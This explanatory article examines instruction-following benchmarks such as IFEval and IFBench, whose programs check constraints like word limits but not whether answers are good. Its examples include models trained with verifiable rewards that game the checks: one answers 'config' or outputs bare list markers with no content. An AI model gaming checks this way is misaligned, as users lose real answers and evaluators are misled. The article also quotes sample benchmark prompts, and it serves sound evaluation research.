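# Instruction-following benchmarks that check constraints but not answer quality

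## Instruction-following benchmarks and where their scores are used

Instruction-following benchmarks are standard tests of how well a language model does what its user tells it to do. Two widely used ones, IFEval and IFBench, score answers with short computer programs. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval. In one of the paper's sample prompts, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests a name, a location and a year, and ends with "Use less than 487 words." The question about the ice rink is the request, or the task the user wants done, and the word limit is a constraint, or an added condition on the answer. The program for this prompt only counts words, so an answer that names the wrong builder or is off topic fails the request but still gets full marks if it stays under the limit.

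Developers publish the resulting percentages under the heading "instruction following", and at least one large evaluation company ranks models by them. Some laboratories also train their models with the same kind of program. Researchers disagree about how much the percentages indicate about answer quality.

### Models, benchmarks and rewards

A large language model (LLM) learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from a very large body of text. At this stage, a model given a question may continue with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with good answers, and usually also on pairs of answers labeled to show which is better. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots.

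Reinforcement learning often follows. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from a second model that has learned people's preferences, or from a program. When it comes from a program, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR suits mathematics and coding, where an answer key or a test suite can show whether an answer is right. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which introduced IFBench, applied the same technique to constraints such as word limits and named it IF-RLVR.

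A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a rule for scoring a model's answers, so that anyone can compare models on the same tasks. The rule is simple for multiple-choice questions, but a request to write an essay or explain a concept has no answer key, so the evaluator has to choose who or what will judge the response.

Human raters can judge answer quality. When Microsoft released MAI Thinking 1 in June 2026, it commissioned a blind comparison with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which professional raters compared pairs of answers. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) reports that the comparison covered 1,276 tasks and focused on how helpful each answer was and whether it advanced the user's goals. An LLM judge is a language model used in place of human raters. It reads the prompt and the answer, then gives a rating or picks the better of two answers.

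A verifier is a program that checks one constraint using only the text of the answer and returns pass or fail. For example, it can check a word limit by splitting the answer into words and counting them, or a ban on commas by searching for a comma. A constraint that a short program can check in this way is a verifiable constraint (Zhou and colleagues call this a "verifiable instruction"). A verifier works without any information about the subject and always returns the same result for the same answer.

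### Why program-checked benchmarks arose

Zhou and colleagues wanted that consistency. In November 2023, they argued that evaluators often cannot tell whether a model has followed an instruction, because the instruction is vague. Two careful readers may disagree, for example, about whether an answer has "a funny tone". They objected that human evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, since its results depend on the biases and inconsistencies of a particular set of annotators. They also objected that an LLM judge's ratings are not guaranteed to be correct, and are misleading if the judging model has serious limitations.

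IFEval excludes vague instructions and uses 25 types of constraint that code can check deterministically. These include a minimum number of words, required or forbidden keywords, a set number of bullet points, an all-lowercase answer, output in JSON (a format that other software can read), and a closing phrase that the answer must reproduce exactly. Each of the benchmark's 541 prompts contains one or more of these constraints.

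The request and the constraints in a prompt often have little to do with each other because of how Zhou and colleagues built the prompts. They began with base prompts and appended one to three randomly selected constraints to each. They then used a language model to help remove illogical combinations, such as a demand for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, and to rephrase the rest so that the wording varied. Finally, they checked and edited the prompts by hand. A question about ice rinks, for example, comes with a limit of fewer than 487 words because a program can check that limit, not because a user would need it.

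The authors acknowledged that very few instructions are completely verifiable, since edge cases always remain. They chose their 25 types of instruction because they thought them "either easy to verify or common in real-world applications", so a type could be included just for being easy to check.

Later work has strengthened the case against relying on LLM judges alone. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), a paper on models whose training text stops at a chosen date, cites a 2024 experiment by Zheng and colleagues with a "null model" that returned the same irrelevant text for every prompt. The null model reached top scores on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench, three benchmarks that use LLM judges. The point-in-time researchers chose IFEval to avoid such failures. IFEval does avoid manipulation of the judge, because it checks answers with programs such as word counters. A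 constant text would also fail many IFEval prompts, since the required keywords and formats change between prompts. But the null model's result was alarming because irrelevant answers scored well, and IFEval's programs don't check relevance either.

The usual justification for program checks is still cost and reproducibility. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) extends these checks to models that take images as well as text. It describes human preference ratings and LLM judging as "costly and difficult to reproduce" and presents IFEval as the objective alternative.

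IFEval soon became too easy. In the original paper, GPT-4 met every constraint on 76.9% of the prompts, and PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, did so on 43.1%. Pyatkin and colleagues found that by 2025 many leading models scored above 80%, including small ones with only two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They attributed much of this to overfitting, meaning that developers had tuned their models to IFEval's 25 constraint types and the skill did not carry over to others. Their replacement, IFBench, has 58 new constraint types and 300 prompts. The requests come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the constraints come from the researchers and other users of language models. Human annotators confirmed that each constraint made sense with its request. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

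IFBench made the constraints harder but kept the same principle of assessment. Pyatkin and colleagues included only constraints that they could easily check with a Python function, again for reproducibility. However, harder constraints can conflict more with the request. A limit of 487 words hardly interferes with an answer about an ice rink. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear more than once, a rule that almost any normal way of writing the recipe would break.

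### Rankings and model reports

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests new models and publishes rankings of them, is the most prominent user of IFBench. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, state that the company assesses instruction following using only IFBench's constraint scores. That was a fair description of its main ranking only for a time. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis added IFBench to the Intelligence Index, its headline composite of several benchmarks, in August 2025. It removed IFBench in June 2026, in a revision that also gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. IFBench therefore no longer affects the number most readers use to compare models.

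Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new models and publishes the results separately. It asks each model 294 questions, five times each, and checks the answers with the official code in its more lenient mode, without rating their quality. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 ranked first in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranking with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. By comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% when Pyatkin and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2025.

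Artificial Analysis' catalogue *AI Model Evaluations* also attaches the label "Instruction Following" to AA-Briefcase, a test built on multi-week business projects. LLM judges check each submission against task-specific criteria and compare the analysis and presentation of rival submissions. AA-Briefcase accounts for 15% of the current index. However, "Instruction Following" is one of several labels on the test, which yields no separate figure for that skill, so the figure Artificial Analysis provides for instruction following is the IFBench percentage.

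Developers present the scores in much the same way. In June 2026 NVIDIA announced Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model with 550 billion parameters, with a table that listed one benchmark for each ability. For instruction following it listed IFBench, on which the model scored 82%, ahead of three Chinese competitors with 74% to 78%. In FriendliAI's copy of the model card, a technical summary that developers publish alongside a model, IFBench is the only row under "Chat & Instruction Following". *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, likewise described IFBench as a measure of "a model's ability to follow instructions" and reported that the model scored 81.4% in Artificial Analysis' own run.

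NVIDIA and Artificial Analysis ran the test separately and got scores within about a percentage point of each other. This counts in the benchmark's favour, because Zhou and colleagues had found that human ratings lacked such reproducibility. The agreement doesn't show whether the answers were any good, since both organisations ran the same kind of check.

Alibaba's Qwen team used the benchmark in the same way two months later, when it released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026. The results table, reproduced in AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.8 27B*, has a row labelled "Instruction following IFBench". The new model scores 79.5 and its predecessor 69.1. Claude Opus 4.6, a far more expensive model from Anthropic, scores 62.5, although it beats Qwen3.8-27B on the table's tests of scientific and multidisciplinary reasoning. The IFBench scores show that Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small, freely downloadable model,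 meets the benchmark's constraints more often than Claude Opus 4.6 does, but the row's label, taken literally, could lead readers to conclude that it follows instructions much better.

IFEval is also still used, especially by developers of small models. Liquid AI, an American company that makes models for phones and laptops, lists it under "Instruction following" in *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge*, with a score of 82.3 for the new model and 72.9 for the one it replaces. The company says instruction following "climbs across the board". For a still smaller model, Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* lists three measures of instruction following: IFEval, IFBench and Multi-IF, which covers several languages and conversations of more than one turn. All three use programs to check constraints, so even together they don't measure answer quality. Liquid AI also maintains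 a leaderboard for compressed models, which take up less memory. The company's *IFBench* page describes a procedure close to that of Artificial Analysis, with the official checks and five attempts at each of the 300 prompts.

Several technical reports rely on constraint scores alone, as Yoon and colleagues say, but some developers add a different kind of test. In December 2025, Amazon reported instruction following for its Nova 2 models with both IFBench and MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations from the data company Scale AI. Microsoft used a blind comparison by human raters, with instruction following included as one of the things people care about in a model.

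Researchers also use the benchmarks to check that a change to a model has done no harm, and their conclusions can depend on small differences in score. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) studies ways of making a model faster by having it predict several tokens at once. It reports a single IFEval run per method to check whether the faster versions still follow instructions. The ordinary model met every constraint on 380 of the 541 prompts (70.2%). The paper's own method, Dual-MTP, scored 2.22 percentage points higher, a difference of 12 prompts. With only one run per method, this gap is weak evidence of an improvement, but the result does suggest that the speed-up caused no large loss in constraint satisfaction.

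The scores influence how laboratories build their models as well as how they describe them. Pyatkin and colleagues observed in 2025 that many technical reports had a section on how the developers had improved instruction following, most often by generating artificial training examples. They single out NVIDIA's report on an earlier model, Nemotron-4 340B, for explaining its method. The developers combined artificial instructions with constraints from IFEval's list.

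## How IFEval and IFBench score an answer

IFEval scores an answer by looking up the constraints in its prompt and running one verifier for each. According to *IFEval*, Google Research's guide to its published code, the evaluator supplies only the prompts and the model's responses. The scoring program matches each response to a stored record of its prompt, which lists the constraint types and their settings, such as the number of words. The record has no field for a correct answer, so the program can't check whether a response is correct, even for a simple factual question.

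### IFEval's constraint types

IFEval's 541 prompts draw on 25 constraint types in nine groups. The largest group, with six types, covers formats that a program can detect: a set number of bullet points, a title in double angle brackets, highlighted passages, labelled sections, JSON output, and an answer picked from a list of options. Four types concern keywords and letters, including words that the answer must avoid. Another four concern length in words, sentences or paragraphs, and three concern capital letters. Two apply to the start or end of the answer, requiring an exact closing phrase or double quotation marks around the whole text. Two require added content, either a postscript or placeholders such as "[address]". Two, which Zhou and colleagues call combinations, require the model to repeat the request before answering it or to give two different answers separated by six asterisks.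 The remaining two groups have one type each, the first specifying the language of the answer and the second banning commas.

Each type is a template with blanks, so the required length can be 450 to 500 words in one prompt and 350 to 400 in another. Zhou and colleagues also varied how the constraints were worded, because uniform wording would make it hard to tell whether a model follows an instruction or has only learned one phrasing of it.

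### The ice-rink prompt, step by step

The prompt about the first artificial ice rink contains a question, a request for three labelled items (name, location and year) and a limit of fewer than 487 words. Zhou and colleagues italicize the verifiable part of the prompt, which is only the word limit. IFEval's constraint type for required keywords could cover the labels, but the program doesn't test for them here.

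The paper's sample answer names John Gamgee, London and 1876. The program first checks that the answer isn't blank. It then counts 11 words, compares 11 with 487 and returns a pass. The table shows the verdicts for other versions of the answer.

| Answer | Words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| John Gamgee, London, 1876, with the three labels | 11 | Pass |
| The same text with Thomas Edison and 1950 | 11 | Pass |
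| "Banana" | 1 | Pass |
| A correct and detailed history of the rink | 600 | Fail |

The answer in the last row should fail, since it breaks the limit the user set. But the first three answers all get the same mark, and only one of them is useful to someone who wants to know who built the rink.

### Strict and loose checks

The strict rule applies each verifier to the answer exactly as the model wrote it:

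is_followed(response, constraint) = True if the response meets the constraint, otherwise False

This produces false negatives, which are answers that a reasonable reader would accept but the program rejects. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the text contains the asterisks that usually mark bold type in plain text, and an exact comparison fails. A polite opening line such as "Sure, here it is:" can also cause a false negative, because its comma breaks a ban on commas and its capital letter breaks an all-lowercase rule, even if the rest of the answer obeys them.

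The loose rule makes allowance for such cases. It uses three edits: removing the asterisks, removing the first line and removing the last line. The program can apply or skip each edit independently, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the answer, including the original. The constraint counts as met if any version meets it:

is_followed_loose(response, constraint) = True if is_followed(version t of the response, constraint) is True for at least one t from 1 to 8

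An answer that passes the strict check always passes the loose one, because the original is among the eight versions. Some answers pass only the loose check, and some of those passes are false positives. Suppose an answer to the ice-rink prompt has 495 words, 12 of them in the first line. The answer is too long, but removing the first line leaves 483 words, so it passes the loose check. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged this problem and offered the loose score as a complement to the strict one. A comment in Google Research's code describes the loose test as "an upper bound for following instructions".

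The code is even more lenient when a prompt has several constraints, because a different one of the eight versions can satisfy each constraint. Suppose a prompt requires at least 100 words and no commas, and the answer is exactly 100 words long, with its only comma in the first line, "Sure, here it is:". The full text meets the length requirement and the text without its first line meets the comma rule, so the prompt counts as passed even though no single version meets both constraints.

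### From single checks to a percentage

There are two ways to turn the verdicts into a score. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy pools the constraints from all prompts and gives the share that the answers meet. If v(i, j) is 1 when the answer to prompt i meets its constraint j and 0 when it doesn't, then:

prompt-level accuracy = (number of prompts i for which every v(i, j) = 1) ÷ (number of prompts)

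instruction-level accuracy = (sum of all v(i, j)) ÷ (number of constraints in all prompts)

The UK AI Security Institute's *IFEval* page documents a version of the test and gives an example with three constraints: no commas, a required number of highlighted sections and a required word count. An answer that meets the last two but contains one comma counts as a failure in prompt-level accuracy, while instruction-level accuracy counts two of the three constraints as met.

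Combining the two levels with the strict and loose rules gives four scores for the same set of answers. IFBench uses the same scheme, and *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports all four scores for several open models that its authors ran on IFBench. The table shows three of these results beside the 2023 figures for IFEval.

| Model | Benchmark | Prompt, strict | Prompt, loose | Instruction, strict | Instruction, loose |
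|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | IFEval | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | IFEval | 43.1% | 47.0% | 55.8% | 59.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | IFBench | 51.0% | 55.0% | 54.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | IFBench | 44.0% | 44.7% | 45.3% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | IFBench | 37.0% | 43.0% | 41.9% | 47.7% |

The loose rule changed GPT-4's result from a fail to a pass on 13 of the 541 prompts, and its lowest and highest scores differ by more than eight percentage points. The choice of score can also change a ranking. Qwen3.5 27B is seven points ahead of Gemma 4 12B on strict prompt-level accuracy but about one point behind it on loose instruction-level accuracy. Chance also matters at this scale. Xu and colleagues calculate that a score near 45% on 300 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of about ±5.6 points.

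The names of the scores can also vary between implementations. context-bench's *ifeval checker*, an independent version of the scorer, returns a strict score, which its documentation describes as an all-or-nothing verdict, and a loose score, described as the fraction of constraints passed. These appear to be what Zhou and colleagues call prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy. Readers can therefore safely compare two published percentages only if they know which formula produced each one.

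### How little text can pass

An empty answer contains no commas, no forbidden words and fewer than 487 words, so a naive program would pass it on all three constraints. Google Research's code prevents this by failing any answer that is empty or contains only blank space, without running the verifier. The loose check applies the same rule to each of its eight versions of the answer. Otherwise, any one-line answer could pass a ban on commas, because removing its only line would leave nothing. Liquid AI states that an empty response also fails every constraint in its runs of IFBench.

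An answer with one visible word passes this safeguard. How much more text it needs depends on the constraint type. The table sorts IFEval's 25 types by the least text that satisfies the wording of each. Word and sentence limits appear twice because they can be upper or lower limits.

| Least text that passes | IFEval constraint types |
|---|---|
| Almost any single word | No commas; forbidden words; at most a given number of words or sentences |
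| A particular word or phrase, or a few words in the right form | Required keywords; one of the listed options; exact closing phrase; postscript; title; quotation marks; JSON; all lowercase; all uppercase; language of the answer |
| A few words or letters, repeated or separated by markers | Bullet points; highlighted passages; placeholders; labelled sections; paragraphs; paragraphs with a fixed first word; two different answers; frequency of a word, a letter or words in capitals |
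| A longer text | At least, or around, a given number of words or sentences; repetition of the request |

The published code examples use answers of this kind. One of Google Research's tests of the language check uses "The response is English" as the entire response. An example in the context-bench documentation bans commas and requires the keyword "hello", and the answer "hello world" scores 1.0 out of 1.0. Programmers keep ordinary software tests like these as short as possible, and nobody presents the responses as good answers. But the tests show that the verifiers work as designed when the answer has no content.

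Constraints that require a longer text are harder to meet by accident, but the text needn't be relevant. One word repeated 300 times meets a 300-word minimum. The requirement to repeat the request comes closest to testing relevance, since the answer has to contain the user's own words. In another of the paper's sample prompts, the user wants a funny name for a new time zone and tells the model to copy out the request first. A program can compare the copy with the original, but it can't check whether what follows is funny, or even a name.

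The constraint "answer with one of the following options" has a similar gap. A program can normally mark a multiple-choice answer as right or wrong, but IFEval stores the options without an answer key, so any option on the list gets full marks.

When a prompt has several constraints, the answer must satisfy all of them, so it must be at least as long as the most demanding one requires. Combining constraints rules out more trivial answers. In the UK AI Security Institute's example, which has three constraints, a one-word answer would fail if the word count is a lower limit, but 300 words of highlighted filler without commas would still pass.

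### What IFBench changed

Pyatkin and colleagues introduced 58 constraint types with IFBench, in seven categories: counting, ratios, words, sentences, format, copying and "custom". Many require control over small details of the text. One type requires every word to have a prime number of letters, another requires two statements for every question, and a third fixes the position of a keyword within a particular sentence.

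For 47 of the 58 types, the researchers added the constraint to a WildChat request that the collection's creators had held back from release, so that no model could have seen it in training. Each prompt has at most two constraints, compared with three in IFEval. Annotators confirmed that each constraint suited its request, and the researchers checked samples by hand for cases in which a model could satisfy the request or the constraint but not both. As a result, the constraints fit their requests better than in IFEval. This shows that a good answer is possible, but the program still doesn't check whether the model gave one. Pyatkin and colleagues also concede that some of their constraints may seem "unnatural or contrived".

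IFBench has two settings. In the single-turn setting, the request and the constraints arrive together, as in IFEval. In the multi-turn setting, the user first makes the request alone and receives an answer, then asks the model to rewrite that answer to obey a constraint. The rewrite should preserve the answer's content while changing its form. The score again depends only on the constraint, so a rewrite that loses the content can score as well as one that keeps it.

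A single word can satisfy some of the harder constraints. "Cat" meets the wording of the rule about prime numbers, a rule that the answer must be in title case, a ban on blank spaces and a limit on how often any word may appear. Other constraints require more, such as brackets nested five levels deep or ten palindromes of at least five characters. Even so, a bare list of palindromes would satisfy the palindrome rule, whatever the user had asked about.

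Two of the three copying types are unusual because they override the original request. One requires the model to repeat the request with a different first word and not answer it, and the other requires it to output a given sentence and ignore everything else. A response that follows either instruction does exactly what the user asked, so checking the constraint also largely checks the quality of the answer.

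It also shrinks in parts of the custom category, whose 11 types are complete tasks with no WildChat request attached. One is to count from 10 to 50 and print only the multiples of 7, which has a single right answer. Another is to list the European capitals above 45 degrees latitude from north to south. Xu and colleagues found that the verifier for that task accepts only a fixed list of 27 capitals in a fixed order, so it does test facts, and an answer with a wrong capital fails. Such cases are rare because the researchers have to be able to write down the full answer in advance. Most custom tasks are looser. For instance, a program can confirm that a table has seven rows and the right column names, but it doesn't check the figures in the table.

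IFBench uses the same scoring rules as IFEval, with one verifier per constraint, a strict and a loose check, and no correct answer for the ordinary requests. In the notes to their published code, Pyatkin and colleagues write that the paper generally reports loose prompt-level accuracy, and that when a model writes out its reasoning first, they remove the reasoning and score only the final answer. They also had an LLM judge rate the quality of some answers, but in a separate experiment whose ratings don't count toward the IFBench score.

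The new constraints also brought new false negatives. Xu and colleagues report that the verifier for nested bullet points, which marks the main bullets with asterisks, fails any answer with an asterisk elsewhere, such as in bold text. The loose check removes asterisks, but that wouldn't help because it would remove the bullets too. A verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer unless its code changes. When Xu and colleagues updated to the latest version of the IFBench code, three answers that had passed no longer did.

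### Scores from 2023 to 2026

When IFEval appeared in 2023, GPT-4 failed almost a quarter of the benchmark's prompts under the strict rule. By 2025, the leading models had little room left to improve on it. In the table that accompanies the IFBench code, OpenAI's o3 scored 95.0% on IFEval and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 91.3%. Even Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored 86.3%. On IFBench, o3 scored 69.3%, Claude 4 Sonnet 42.3% and Qwen 3 8B 35.0%.

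Pyatkin and colleagues took these gaps as evidence of overfitting. The gaps alone can't establish that, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, and a model with no special preparation for IFEval would also have done worse on it. Their training experiments are more direct evidence. Adding more of IFEval's own constraint types to the training data raised IFEval scores but made little difference on IFBench. Overfitting and harder constraints probably both contributed to the gaps, but the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

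IFBench has since moved much of the way toward saturation, as IFEval did. Artificial Analysis lists Grok 4.3 at 83.3% in its November 2026 ranking, about 14 points above o3's score from 2025. The gap is approximate because the two scores come from different evaluators with somewhat different procedures. Pyatkin and colleagues called IFEval saturated when many leading models had passed 80%, and the top models on IFBench have now passed that mark too.

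### ComplexIF and the search for harder constraints

Xu and colleagues responded to saturation in November 2026 with ComplexIF, which places the constraints in longer conversations. Its verifiable split has 1,245 tasks with four to ten user turns and one to three constraints each. The constraints come from IFBench, and the user states them at different points in the conversation. Only the model's final response counts, and it must obey all of them, including those from the first turn. (A separate split covers matters such as tone and audience, with LLM judges in place of programs.)

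The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 48.4% of the verifiable tasks, and the average over 14 models was 25.1%. The length of the conversation made no detectable difference, but models passed fewer tasks when there were more constraints. On average, they passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Individual constraints were about as hard to meet in longer lists as in shorter ones, but a single miss fails the whole task. If a model met each constraint independently with probability q, it would pass a task with k constraints with probability q^k. The models did better than this formula predicts by about three percentage points with two constraints and six with three. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to hard tasks on which a model misses several constraints at once.

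One example shows how fine the distinctions are. The user asks for a poem in which the last word of each sentence becomes the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so the program rejected the poem. Gemini 3.1 Pro's poem passed, and neither result depended on which poem was better.

ComplexIF thus keeps IFEval's principle by multiplying the verifiers' results, each 0 or 1, to get the task score. Xu and colleagues write that a model must control the form of its response while the response "still serves the user's request", but the score for this split doesn't measure whether it does. They had to leave out the task about European capitals, one of the few IFBench types that test facts, because a response containing only a list of capitals can't also answer a different question.

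Their check that every task is solvable has the same limit. A strong model wrote up to eight final responses to each conversation, and the researchers kept the task if at least one response passed all the verifiers. This shows that the constraints can be satisfied together, but not that the passing response was a good answer to the user.

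## Compliance with constraints and fulfilment of the request

A compliant but poor answer passes every constraint check but does not adequately fulfil the request. This definition excludes brilliant answers that break a constraint, as well as plain, brief answers that give users what they wanted. The one-word reply "Banana" to the question about the first ice rink is an extreme, invented example, but real models also give compliant answers that are empty, too thin or wrong.

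### Empty, thin and wrong answers

Yoon and colleagues show an uninformative answer from a model they trained with IF-RLVR. The user asked what a short piece of Python code does and said the response should not repeat any word more than five times. The model answered only "config", which passed the constraint check, but an LLM judge rated its quality 1 out of 10. Before the training, the model had explained the code in three sentences. That answer also passed, and the judge rated it 7.

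An empty answer can also be long, as in an example from Pyatkin and colleagues. A user asks what price cut would bring a flower shop the highest daily profit. The constraints require at least 972 words, four keywords, at least five uses of the word "interview" and at least six highlighted passages. The model highlighted the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" and repeated them over and over. The solution is a cut of 19.6 yuan, for a profit of 10,404 yuan, but the printed output contains no numbers.

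Thin answers stay on the subject but leave out much of what the user needs. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added a small ban, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the", to each of 40 ordinary requests for explanations, advice and comparisons. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B answered a question with a structured explanation of 685 tokens, but when commas were banned it wrote a flat summary of 297 tokens. For most of the bans, the models complied more than 90% of the time, so a verifier would have given nearly all of these answers full marks.

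A response can address the request and meet every constraint but still be wrong. One IFEval prompt asks how many gallons of milk Jennifer can buy with 10 dollars if a gallon costs 3 dollars. The response must include the word "remainder" and avoid "divide" and "answer", so "Jennifer can buy five gallons with no remainder" would pass. Another prompt asks whether the moon landing was government propaganda and requires one of three set phrases, so the false answer "My answer is yes." would also pass.

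These failures can overlap, since a thin answer may also contain errors. Some are easier to spot than others. It is obvious that "config" explains nothing, but a reader or LLM judge without knowledge of the subject may accept a long, fluent answer that is wrong.

### Short answers, verifier errors and broken constraints

The sample answer to the ice-rink question has only 11 words but supplies everything the user asked for. Shortness alone doesn't show that an answer is poor, although it can lower some quality ratings. Yoon and colleagues told their LLM judges to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, and a complete 11-word answer could lose marks for depth and creativity. A low rating is a reason to read the answer but doesn't prove that it is poor.

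Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested whether their models had lost content or only padding. For 192 pairs of answers, they had GPT-4o list the factual claims in the unconstrained answer and look for each one in the constrained answer. Only 49.8% of the claims were still there, too few for the models to have cut only padding. The result was clearest for the ban on bullet points, numbered lists and dashes, where answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims.

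The researchers also asked ten people with scientific or technical training to rate pairs of answers without knowing which was which. Ratings for coverage, comprehensiveness, correctness and helpfulness fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as ratings for conciseness and readability. For Llama 3.1 8B, rated helpfulness fell by 27%. These ratings are more direct evidence of a loss to the user than the claim count, because few users need every fact in a long answer and one with fewer claims may still be adequate.

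Verifier errors are a separate problem. When the loose check passes a 495-word answer despite a limit of fewer than 487 words, more careful code could correct the error. The "config" answer met its constraint, since no word appeared more than five times, so a better word counter would not have caught it.

The opposite failure is a useful answer that breaks a constraint. In another of Yoon and colleagues' examples, the user asks for a list defining preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The table compares three versions of the same model.

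| Version of the model | Answer | Constraint | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before IF-RLVR | Defines all four terms, without the markers | Fail | 5 |
| After IF-RLVR | Puts a marker before each term and defines none of them | Pass | 1 |
| After training with a modified reward | Defines all four terms, with the markers | Pass | 6 |

A benchmark that checks only the markers would rank the model's original answer below a bare list of the user's own words. The last row shows that a model could meet the constraint and still define the terms.

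### When the constraint limits the answer

It isn't always clear whether the model or the constraint is to blame for a poor answer that passes the check. Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, a question and received a full explanation, which three LLM judges rated 9.33 on average. When they added the constraint that the response include exactly five numbers, the model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but received an average rating of 2.00. Even if "No." counts as a reply to the question, the digits add nothing to it. The model is responsible for this poor answer, since almost any explanation can accommodate five numbers.

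The tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice is harder to classify. Such a recipe is possible: "Whisk yolks with sugar. Fold in mascarpone. Dip ladyfingers into espresso, layer both, chill overnight, dust cocoa." An experienced cook could work from these 17 words. They omit the quantities, which the writer could add only without repeating a number or unit. The recipe looks thin next to an ordinary one, mostly because of the constraint.

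Pyatkin and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a request for a one-sentence summary in which each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet. They remark that the best summary would probably not take that form. Suppose the text reports that a bakery closed early on Friday because its oven broke. "A baker closed doors early Friday given heating issues" follows the rule and conveys most of the story, although "heating issues" is vague. "A bear chased dogs" also follows the rule but has nothing to do with the text.

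These cases suggest refining the definition so that an answer's adequacy is judged against the best answer the constraints allow, not the best answer of any kind. By that standard, the 17-word recipe is arguably adequate, whereas the single word "tiramisu", which also repeats nothing, is poor. The sentence about the baker is a fair summary, unlike the one about the bear.

The same standard affects how to interpret a drop in quality between an unconstrained and a constrained answer. The constraint may make part of the drop unavoidable, and only the rest is the model's failure. The unavoidable part is close to zero with five numbers but large with the tiramisu rule.

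Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found a practical way to estimate the two parts. They let a model answer freely and then asked it to rewrite its answer under the constraint without losing content. They tried this on ten prompts, using two constraints, a ban on commas and a ban on the word "the". When Llama 3.1 8B saw the constraint from the start, its answers were 49% as long as its unconstrained ones. When it rewrote its unconstrained answers, the rewrites were 96% as long. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 52% and 91%. So these two models could write much fuller answers within the rules than they normally did.

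Qwen 2.5 7B recovered less, from 13% to 59%. Either the bans hurt this model more or it was worse at rewriting. The experiment measured length, which is only a rough guide to content, but it shows that the bans didn't force the models to be so brief.

The word "adequately" still leaves room for judgment, because quality is a matter of degree. No rating on a ten-point scale marks exactly where answers become poor, so any count of compliant but poor answers depends partly on the cutoff the evaluator chooses.

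### Whether the score measures instruction following

Validity is the question of whether a test measures what people take it to measure. The case against using constraint scores as a measure of instruction following has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The score depends only on whether the answer meets the constraints.
2. Following an instruction includes fulfilling the request.
3. In real models, meeting constraints and fulfilling requests can come apart.
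4. Therefore, the score alone does not measure instruction following.

The score depends only on the constraints, except in the few IFBench tasks where the constraint and the request are the same.

Surge AI (2025), a company that supplies human-written data to AI developers, argues that a model could write "complete nonsense" and still score perfectly on one of IFEval's own prompts. The user wants a short proposal for research on how language evolves, in at least 250 words, without commas and without the letter "c". The letter ban rules out words basic to the subject, such as "change", "lexical" and "discourse". Surge AI offers a sample sentence in which people "talk different over long time periods" and birds sometimes migrate. The sentence has no commas and no "c", but at 16 words it would fail the length requirement. Repeated 16 times, it comes to 256 words and should pass all three checks.

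Surge AI has a commercial interest in this criticism. Meta used the company as the outside vendor for a rival benchmark, according to *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), and Surge AI's post ends by recommending that benchmark. In another post about it, Surge AI calls for an end to "artificial constraints" in tests like IFEval. But anyone can check the point about nonsense against IFEval's rules. Surge AI's claim that the instructions people give and those a program can verify have "almost no overlap" is more doubtful. The company gives no figures for it, and people do ask for word limits, banned words and JSON output.

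Statements by the benchmarks' own creators support the second premise, that following an instruction includes fulfilling the request. Pyatkin and colleagues define the skill that IFBench tests as performing a task, such as summarization, while adhering to one or more constraints. Zhou and colleagues introduce IFEval by warning that a model that misunderstands instructions could do serious harm in healthcare or autonomous systems. That danger comes mainly from doing the wrong task, rather than from breaking a formatting constraint such as a limit on commas. Xu and colleagues call the program-checked and judge-checked parts of ComplexIF "complementary sides" of instruction following, which implies that neither part covers all of it.

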